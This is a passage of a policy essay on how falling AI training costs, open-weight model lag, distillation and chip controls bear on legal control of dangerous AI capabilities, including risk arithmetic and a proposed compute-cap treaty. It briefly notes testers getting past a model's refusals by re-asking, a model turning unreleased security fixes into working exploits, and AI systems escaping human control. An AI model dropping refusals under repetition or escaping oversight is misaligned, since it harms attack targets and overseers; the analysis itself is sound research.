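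Ho admits that a rate as high as 10× is odd. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, since developers now filter their text heavily and use other models to write some of it. Larger training runs would explain more, because they increase the transformer's advantage. Ho isn't sure that the two together are enough, which is a reason to take the lower half of the interval seriously, especially for anyone whose budget is not growing.

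### Why GPT-2 became cheaper more slowly

Karpathy's 2026 run is the best direct evidence of how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or only 2.5× a year, including the effect of cheaper computing. If compute per dollar improved by 1.5× a year, hardware accounts for a factor of 17. That leaves a factor of about 35 for better methods and data, or 1.7× a year. Gundlach's lower estimate of the fall in cost would leave even less for methods and data.

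Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest two reasons. First, GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so a developer who reproduces it gets little of the benefit that appears only in large runs. Second, GPT-2 was already a transformer in 2019, so the developer gains nothing more from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for most of the measured progress since 2012.

The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so by that measure the rate of progress is zero. A rate estimated from old models therefore may not apply to the next few years, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

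The example of GPT-2 doesn't establish how soon others can match frontier models. It is most relevant to people who want a small model, and most of the models that worry governments cost about a million times as much to train.

### From $208 million to $100,000

A simple projection shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose that compute per dollar improves by 1.5× a year, the long-run trend that Genewein and colleagues report. The yearly fall in cost is then 1.5 times the rate of algorithmic progress, and the waiting time is:

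years = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(1.5 × algorithmic progress)

The cost must fall 2,080-fold to go from $208 million to $100,000. At the 10× annual rate, the cost falls 15-fold each year, so the wait is log(2,080) ÷ log(15), or 2.8 years. The table also covers richer buyers and the two ends of Ho's interval.

| Budget for the run | Wait at 2× a year | Wait at 10× a year | Wait at 50× a year |
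|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| $1 million | 4.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| $100,000 | 7.0 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

Seven years is long enough for a government to write a law, set up an agency and correct its early mistakes, but 1.8 years might not be enough to finish the law. Nobody can yet say with confidence which estimate is closer to the truth, so a policy that works only at one end of the range is risky.

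The hardware assumption is more certain than others and matters least. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a lower figure of about 1.3× a year, which would lengthen the middle estimate from 2.8 years to 3.0.

One assumption is that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. In the middle case, the $100,000 run uses about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/660 as many as the original. If the best methods work only in large runs, a buyer on this budget will lose part of their benefit, and the wait will be longer than the table shows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only those with enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities stop improving once compute stops growing. But the paper also suggests that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might work harder on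 methods for small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The table also assumes that small buyers can use the same methods and data as everyone else. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested something close to this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much compute, improvements shared by the whole field, and the advantages of particular developers each contributed to scores on a benchmark of exam-style questions. Shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. But every major developer got more out of its compute than the small ones did. DeepSeek's advantage was 2.3×, and Microsoft's, the largest, was about 61×.

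At 10× a year, a disadvantage of 2.3× would add just over four months to a small buyer's wait, and a disadvantage of 61× would add about 21 months. The larger figure probably overstates the effect of secrecy, because the measure of a company's advantage also includes good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers, and outsiders can get some of both. Even within one company, two models could differ in efficiency by more than 40×, so a small buyer who copied a published recipe might do much better or worse than average.

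Finally, the projection assumes steady progress, although one discovery could bring a sudden jump. Like DeepSeek's figure for V3, it also covers only the last training run, so the table understates a buyer's total cost and the time a regulator has before others catch up. Distillation reduces both, but the estimates of 10× or more already include some of its effect, so subtracting it again would count that part twice.

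*The Closing Window* describes the practical result for a law that applies above a fixed amount of training compute. Models with the same capability will fall below the threshold, so governments will have to lower it, and eventually the clusters that can train such models may be too small to monitor.

### Why the largest spenders still get there first

Cheaper training does not necessarily let small developers catch up with large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance over time, for the richest developer as well as the poorest.

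One illustration uses three kinds of developer: a large company trying to advance the frontier, a middling one with a substantial budget, and an individual or academic group with very little money. None of them can initially train a model with a particular capability. As training becomes more efficient, the large company manages it, then the middling company, and later the individual or academic group. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that the others can't afford. A capability therefore spreads, but the leader keeps its lead, and new dangers tend to appear first at a few companies that a government can identify.

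The basic model assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Large companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep more of their discoveries secret, which widens the gap, while published or stolen weights narrow it.

Later data support their point about the leaders. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from the top model of the study's earliest period to the top model of its latest, while shared improvements gave a 7.5-fold gain. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

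The biggest spenders usually, but not always, develop a capability first. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took only about 10^20 operations to train. That would cost around $200 at the prices used here. They suggest that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, in which case a danger could appear without any large training run.

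The leader's advantage also disappears when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them gains almost nothing and everyone catches up. Harmful uses may have similar ceilings. If a model is good enough to help with a weapon, a better model elsewhere protects people only if its owner can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think such defence is plausible against cyberattacks, since the stronger model could find and fix weaknesses first, but are less hopeful about biology.

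### How far open-weight models lag

The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the period from January to late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for noise, they recalculated the scores many times on resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

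That rule favors open-weight models, because a model can count as having caught up while still scoring lower. If Epoch had required a higher score, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Under the stricter rule, it was at least five months behind at release. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months. The difference between three months and four is too small to show much of a trend.

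Cyber capabilities matter more to the argument about control, and several groups have measured how long others take to match them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

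In October, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). Lyptus Research independently estimated it at 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The two groups used different tests and models, so it is fairly reassuring that their estimates agree.

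AISI had found a longer lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It warns against assuming this will continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded, and the open-weight models in its study had matched only models released before those jumps.

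These figures probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Scores on public benchmarks rise faster than the underlying skill when a developer trains on similar questions, keeps whichever version of the model scores best, or accidentally trains on internet text that contains the answers. Every company can do this, but Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably do it more aggressively. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so a capability may exist for months before outsiders can start measuring how long others take to match it.

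AISI may also have made a smaller error in the other direction, slightly underestimating the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch's researchers gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and it turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Some capable models can also run without a data centre. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

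Given the projection above, a lag of four to seven months means that somebody with $100,000 will usually be able to download a capability long before they can afford to train it. That holds only as long as companies with large budgets keep publishing weights, and some have wavered. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Anson Ho, describes Meta's retreat from open release and its later plan to offer open versions "eventually", as well as signs that Alibaba was moving the same way. If all such companies stopped publishing weights, the wait would be closer to the years in the table, except for anyone who stole the weights.

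### What distillation adds

The companies that publish the best open-weight models have much less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers whether such companies stay only months behind by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models.

Companies with less money seem unlikely to catch up through better inventions alone, since richer ones can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Followers do copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models, and even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training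 run.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. If the accusation is correct, the three companies had useful data, but that doesn't show how much of their progress came from it.

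Experiments on open-weight models give a better idea of the size of the effect, though the results vary a great deal with the test. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs from its own R1 model. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9%. On graduate-level science questions, however, R1 scored 71.5% and the small model 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A small model can therefore learn a narrow skill cheaply from a strong teacher, but it can't acquire all of the teacher's abilities.

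Ho roughly estimates that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not ten-fold. This would close much, but not all, of the gap between the Chinese companies and the leaders. The reduction could be much larger for someone who wants only one dangerous skill, and averages over many benchmarks would hide this.

Distillation has other limits. A follower still has to build the systems in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own mistakes, because training on copied answers alone does not seem to produce strong reasoning across many kinds of work. A leading company can also cut off the supply of answers by keeping its best model for itself or selected customers, though that would slow down honest competitors and customers too.

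Whether the lag will stay this short is uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model ten weeks later that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, since a model can match its rivals on general tests and be worse at cyberattacks, but the release shows how quickly such estimates can become outdated. Ho, writing in April, thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips. Ho also expected the leaders to gain an advantage from using AI in their own research.

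## Testing whether low barriers support legal control or defeat it

If people can download a dangerous capability a few months after it first appears, a great many will have it, including some who mean harm. This makes legal control seem more necessary but also less likely to work, because an agency that can closely watch ten organisations cannot do the same for ten thousand. Supporters who argue for legal control because many people could build the technology therefore also need to assume that a control would stop enough of those people to justify the burdens it imposes, and they often leave this assumption unstated. Whether it is true depends on how many people there are, how often they try, and what happens if the control fails to stop one of them.

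### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N people or groups have the capability, that each of them attempts a catastrophic attack in a given year with probability r, and that a control stops a fraction d of the attempts. Each actor then succeeds with probability r(1 − d), and the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is:

1 − (1 − r(1 − d))^N

The table sets r at 1%. The inputs are illustrations, since nobody knows r or N for any real AI capability. The formula also assumes that the actors succeed or fail independently.

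| Actors | Yearly risk, no control | Control stops 90% | Control stops 99% | Needed to hold the risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 99.99% |

Suppose each actor has a 1% chance of making an attempt. A control that stops 90% of attempts works well against ten actors, leaving about a 1% risk that any attempt succeeds. The same control is practically useless against 10,000 actors, because at least one attempt would almost certainly succeed. To hold the risk at 1% for the larger group, the control could let through only one attempt in 10,000.

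As more actors gain a capability, the benefit of the 90% control, and so the case for it, rises and then falls. The control cuts the yearly risk by about 9 percentage points with ten actors, 54 with a hundred, and 70 with roughly 250, but by only 37 with a thousand and close to zero with 10,000. The benefit peaks when the actors would together make about 2.6 attempts a year if nobody stopped them. If each actor were a hundred times less likely to try, the peak would come at roughly 25,000 actors instead of 250.

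All this assumes that a single success is so bad that later ones hardly matter. With most crime, though, the harm adds up. Ten thousand actors with r at 1% make about 100 attempts a year, and a control that stops 90% of them cuts the successes from 100 to 10. By that measure, even an imperfect control always prevents some harm, and it prevents more as the number of actors grows. The objection that some people will always get through is therefore a poor argument against using control to reduce fraud, though it is a good one against relying on control to prevent the end of civilisation.

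The risk also grows with time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses much the same formula to model how long a civilisation survives once thousands or millions of people have the means to end it. If each of N actors has a yearly chance P of succeeding, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ny). An overall risk of 1% a year gives even odds of a catastrophe within 69 years. Keeping the total risk over 50 years to 1%, with 10,000 actors, would require a control that stops 99.9998% of attempts.

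### Changing the assumptions

Real actors differ, and an appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the formula to groups with different probabilities. When the probabilities are small, each group's contribution is roughly its size multiplied by its probability. If 10,000 hobbyists each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and one terrorist group had a 50% chance, the hobbyists would account for 0.1 expected attempts a year and the group for 0.5. A licensing law that nearly every hobbyist obeyed would reduce the total only from 0.6 to about 0.5, because the group would ignore it. Cheaper AI is most dangerous if it puts a capability within reach of people who already want to use it for harm, which is hard to judge from the number of people who could build a model.

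Failures are not independent either. A control might stop every attempt in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth, perhaps because someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model. It would still stop 90% of attempts on average. With 10,000 actors, the chance of at least one success in a given year would be about 10%, compared with over 99.9% if failures were independent, but the bad year would bring around 100 attacks at once. AI controls may well fail in this way, since anyone can use a leaked file.

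The formula also counts every attempt that the control misses as a success. If there are 10,000 actors and only one attempt in 100 would succeed without the control, the control needs to stop 99% of attempts to keep the risk at 1%, rather than 99.99%.

The best case for doubting the danger from small groups is that attacks are hard to carry out even with the right information. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI may lower the information barriers to a biological attack but leaves many practical steps. An attacker still needs materials, special equipment and hands-on skill that is hard to learn from text. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early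 1990s killed nobody. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to individuals and small groups.

Aum is evidence for the other side as well, because it shows that some groups want to kill on a large scale. The practical difficulties will also offer less protection if AI systems get better at helping people overcome them. They protect against biological attacks much more than against cyberattacks, for which a computer may be all the equipment an attacker needs.

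### Bostrom's easily made bomb

Hanson was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had asked what governments would have to do if mass destruction were easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He regards it as luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

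In the imagined history, the American government might try to ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain why without giving the secret away. Students shut out of the field would guess at the reason, and some would work it out and tell others. Foreign scientists would discover the secret independently. The government might then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some, and broken glass would lie around for decades. Even in the optimistic version, people destroy many cities before harsh policing brings the danger under control.

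The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of global output for more than a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

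A technology that is harder to develop can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years.

He thinks persuasion and deterrence would not be enough because some people, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that number would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the possible requirements are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude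 on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome in only about 7.5% of cases.

That leaves preventive policing, which Bostrom illustrates with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers intervene when it finds some. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Every country would have to take part, because one that refused could become a base for attackers. Bostrom therefore adds that the world would also need effective global governance.

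He does not recommend building it. Among other dangers, he warns that it could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and he declines to judge whether it would do more good than harm overall. The essay follows the argument "anyone could do it, so the law must stop them" to its conclusion. If the capability were as easy to get as glass and batteries, licensing developers would not come close to stopping everyone, and enforcing the law would require watching the whole population.

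AI is not yet in that position, because the most capable models still take huge computing clusters to train. Some of Bostrom's milder suggestions fit it better. For instance, governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that sell it as a service, instead of letting anyone own a machine that makes DNA. A hosted AI model works the same way.

### What near-perfect enforcement would cost

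One drawback of very high values of d is that most suspects would be innocent. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe and 100 of them are planning to. A screening system that catches practically every plotter, but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, will flag about 10,000 innocent people, or 100 for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would accept imprisoning people at this ratio after the loss of several great cities. Few people would accept it before such a disaster, when it would be most needed.

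Kapoor and Narayanan expect a similar escalation for AI. A government serious about keeping a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted access to the strongest models, and it would need continuing authority over what companies and researchers release. They ask supporters of control where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for each new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries.

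Their main precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The United States government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed built-in ways for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows how much a government can lose by restricting a tool with many good uses. It is less useful for judging the size of the danger, since nobody could have killed a million people with encryption software.

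Some controls are less intrusive. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe chip export controls as modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare if governments did it well. The severe harms come from trying to stop nearly everyone indefinitely from having a capability that keeps getting cheaper.

### Acting while few can build it

One response is to act early, while N is still small. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes this case in *The Closing Window*. He wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, though he does not call for an immediate halt. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability, which the table sorts by his estimate of how hard each would be to reverse.

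| Reversal | Ways to lose the ability to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that make compute limits ineffective; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can keep itself running without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
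| Possible | Evasion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the reversible losses are political. A government that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening incident. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The losses that Barnett thinks are almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge and computer files, which no one can take back once others have them.

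The barrier falls most when a dangerous model first exists, because a few chips can then run a model that took many thousands to train. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, and a state has no known way to prove to another that it has deleted them all. N in the formula starts as the number of organisations able to train the model and becomes the number of people able to run it once somebody releases the weights. This is a strong reason for controlling training rather than use, at least for models whose misuse would be catastrophic.

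It is a weaker reason for confidence that the controls would last. Algorithmic progress is first on the list of irreversible losses, and it is already happening, so any compute limit would have to keep falling. Barnett accepts that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. Early action would therefore reduce the loss of liberty but not prevent it.

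His advice to act without waiting for clear signals is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden, such as recording where chips are, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and opening talks between the United States and China. The advice cannot justify burdensome measures by itself, because somebody could have given it five years ago and could give it again five years from now. Diplomacy may be the slowest of these precautions. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened an unofficial dialogue between Americans and Chinese since 2019, and in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* its delegates are still exploring whether their governments could feasibly coordinate against misuse by non-state groups.

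### Adapting to what has already spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. As costs fall, a rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. A rule aimed only at the most capable models of the day might remain workable, but would leave the dangers of earlier models uncontrolled.

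They compare the choice to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build sea walls. *Adaptation* to AI means reducing the harm from a capability, assuming that people have it. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt, for example by hiding staff contact details (*avoidance*). It can train its staff to spot fake messages and limit who can open sensitive files (*defence*). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so stolen files are worth less (*remedy*).

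The many-actors formula shows why such measures might succeed where a single control fails. If four layers of protection each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them, and they fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets through all four, which is the 99.99% protection that 10,000 actors require. Real layers won't be fully independent, since an attacker clever enough to beat one may also beat the next, so the actual protection would be lower. Even so, four mediocre protections look easier to achieve than one that almost never fails, and control over AI development can be one of the four. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a supplement to such controls.

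Wide access to AI can help with defence. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that find security flaws in software on a scale no human could match. These tools have been freely available for years, so attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. In biology, blocking a model's knowledge of viruses could hinder students and doctors as well as terrorists.

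How much open access helps defenders depends on whether they act on what they find. A large software company can test its own code with the same model its attackers use and fix the flaws it finds. A school, a small hospital or a power company may not have anyone to do this work, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such places will be at real risk. With a new pathogen, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders may have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. The case for open access is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, but even in cybersecurity, giving defenders access some weeks or months early could help a great deal.

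### Preventing a capability or delaying it

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish controls meant to keep a capability out of dangerous hands permanently from controls meant to delay its arrival. Permanent prevention is harder because it has to keep working as the number of capable actors grows, while a delay only has to last until something else is ready.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, draws this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks that trying to stop access indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone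 with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying release, or by forecasting capabilities so that preparation starts earlier.

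The preparation is a lot of work. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other vital services, building the best available models into widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalent models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines and drugs that each work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

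Open-weight models are mostly four to seven months behind, which is enough time for some of these jobs but far too little for others. A company can repair a known flaw in its software within weeks, but new vaccine factories take years. A six-month delay to a model that helps with cyberattacks could therefore do a lot of good, while the same delay to one that helps design pathogens might achieve little unless governments had begun preparing long before. Anyone who proposes a delay should name the defence to be built in that time, who will pay for it, and roughly when it will be ready. Otherwise, a temporary restriction could become permanent by default, or expire without having made anyone safer.

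Governments may well waste the time. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have neglected this kind of preparation because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. Bostrom also doubts that governments will act quickly once a danger is obvious, since decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. He proposes building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby, but that would give any future government a tool for oppression.

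Adaptation has another limit. Toner says her argument covers people who misuse AI, not AI systems that escape human control. Societies have long experience of adapting to people misusing dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. That danger would probably appear first in the newest and most expensive models, which only a few organisations can train. Legal control is most likely to work there, because regulators would need to watch only a dozen or so developers. But this case for legal control depends on such models still being hard to build, whereas the argument started from the premise that advanced AI is easy to develop.

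## Controlling chips and computing power

Frontier models are still hard to build largely because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Many proposals for legal control therefore start with the chips, although a law could also regulate several other things that go into a model or come out of it. How well each could be controlled depends on how much of it officials can see and how easily people can copy or replace it.

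| Point of control | What officials can see | How easily it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff of known companies, but not someone working alone | Researchers can move abroad and teach others |
| Companies | The few developers at the frontier, but not most small ones | Founders can start again in another country |
| Chips | Large data centres, but not a few servers in an ordinary building | Only a handful of factories can make more |
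| Weights | Very little once a copy leaves the developer's servers | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Knowledge | Published papers, but not what people know | Copying costs almost nothing |
| Uses | Requests to a hosted model, but nothing on a private machine | Anyone with the weights can repeat a use |

Chips are easier for a government to track than files, because a missing chip is only one chip, while a leaked file can be copied an unknown number of times. Few firms make chips, and chips are also excludable, meaning that an owner can stop others from using them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats this point from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and proposes training models on consumer machines to end the dependence on large data centres.

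*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator could monitor all of these factories or stop production at them.

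### From sales records to caps on training

The simplest measure is to track sales. An authority would record each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it, and block transfers to buyers outside the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working even if having only a few chips becomes dangerous, because the authority would track every chip separately. Barnett goes further in *The Closing Window* and suggests limiting what small buyers can purchase directly, so that they rent from cloud companies instead. That would keep chips in a few large sites, but a clinic that wanted to keep patient records on its own AI servers might not be able to buy the chips.

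Sales records don't show who uses a chip. American export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", the investor Stephen Wu explains in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia can legally own Nvidia chips that a customer in Shenzhen uses remotely. Governments could close this gap by making cloud companies verify their customers' identity, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs such a scheme even to enforce its existing rules. Yet only two of the eight proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Most users would hardly notice the checks if they applied only to large orders. For example, 10^24 operations cost about $2 million at $3 per chip-hour.

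A government can also require developers to report large training runs. This is the usual purpose of a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Developers can multiply parameters by training tokens before they start, so they know in advance whether the rule covers them, though not what the model will be able to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, but fairly easy to measure. It recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on them. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 mainly works this way. Under the plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), those in charge of AI hardware would report its use to a national and an international agency, and limits agreed through the international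 agency would become law in each member country.

Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could do better. Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings and leave fewer records, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as an agreement's thresholds are lowered, the search for hidden chips will be the first part to fail.

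Future chips could transmit their location and stop working if it couldn't be verified. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a mechanism able to resist a competent government would probably take two to five years to develop. The paper's own proposal relies on inspectors instead, and adds the strictest measure, a cap on training.

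### An agreement with a cap

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the full text of a treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The table shows the treaty's limits on training and what each amount of compute would cost to rent, using the same assumptions as earlier.

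| Training run | Rule | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to $21,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | $21,000 to $2.1 million |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Over $2.1 million |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned | Over $208,000 |

In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. People could keep running existing models. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger because nobody knows where that level is, and to leave a margin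 for better methods.

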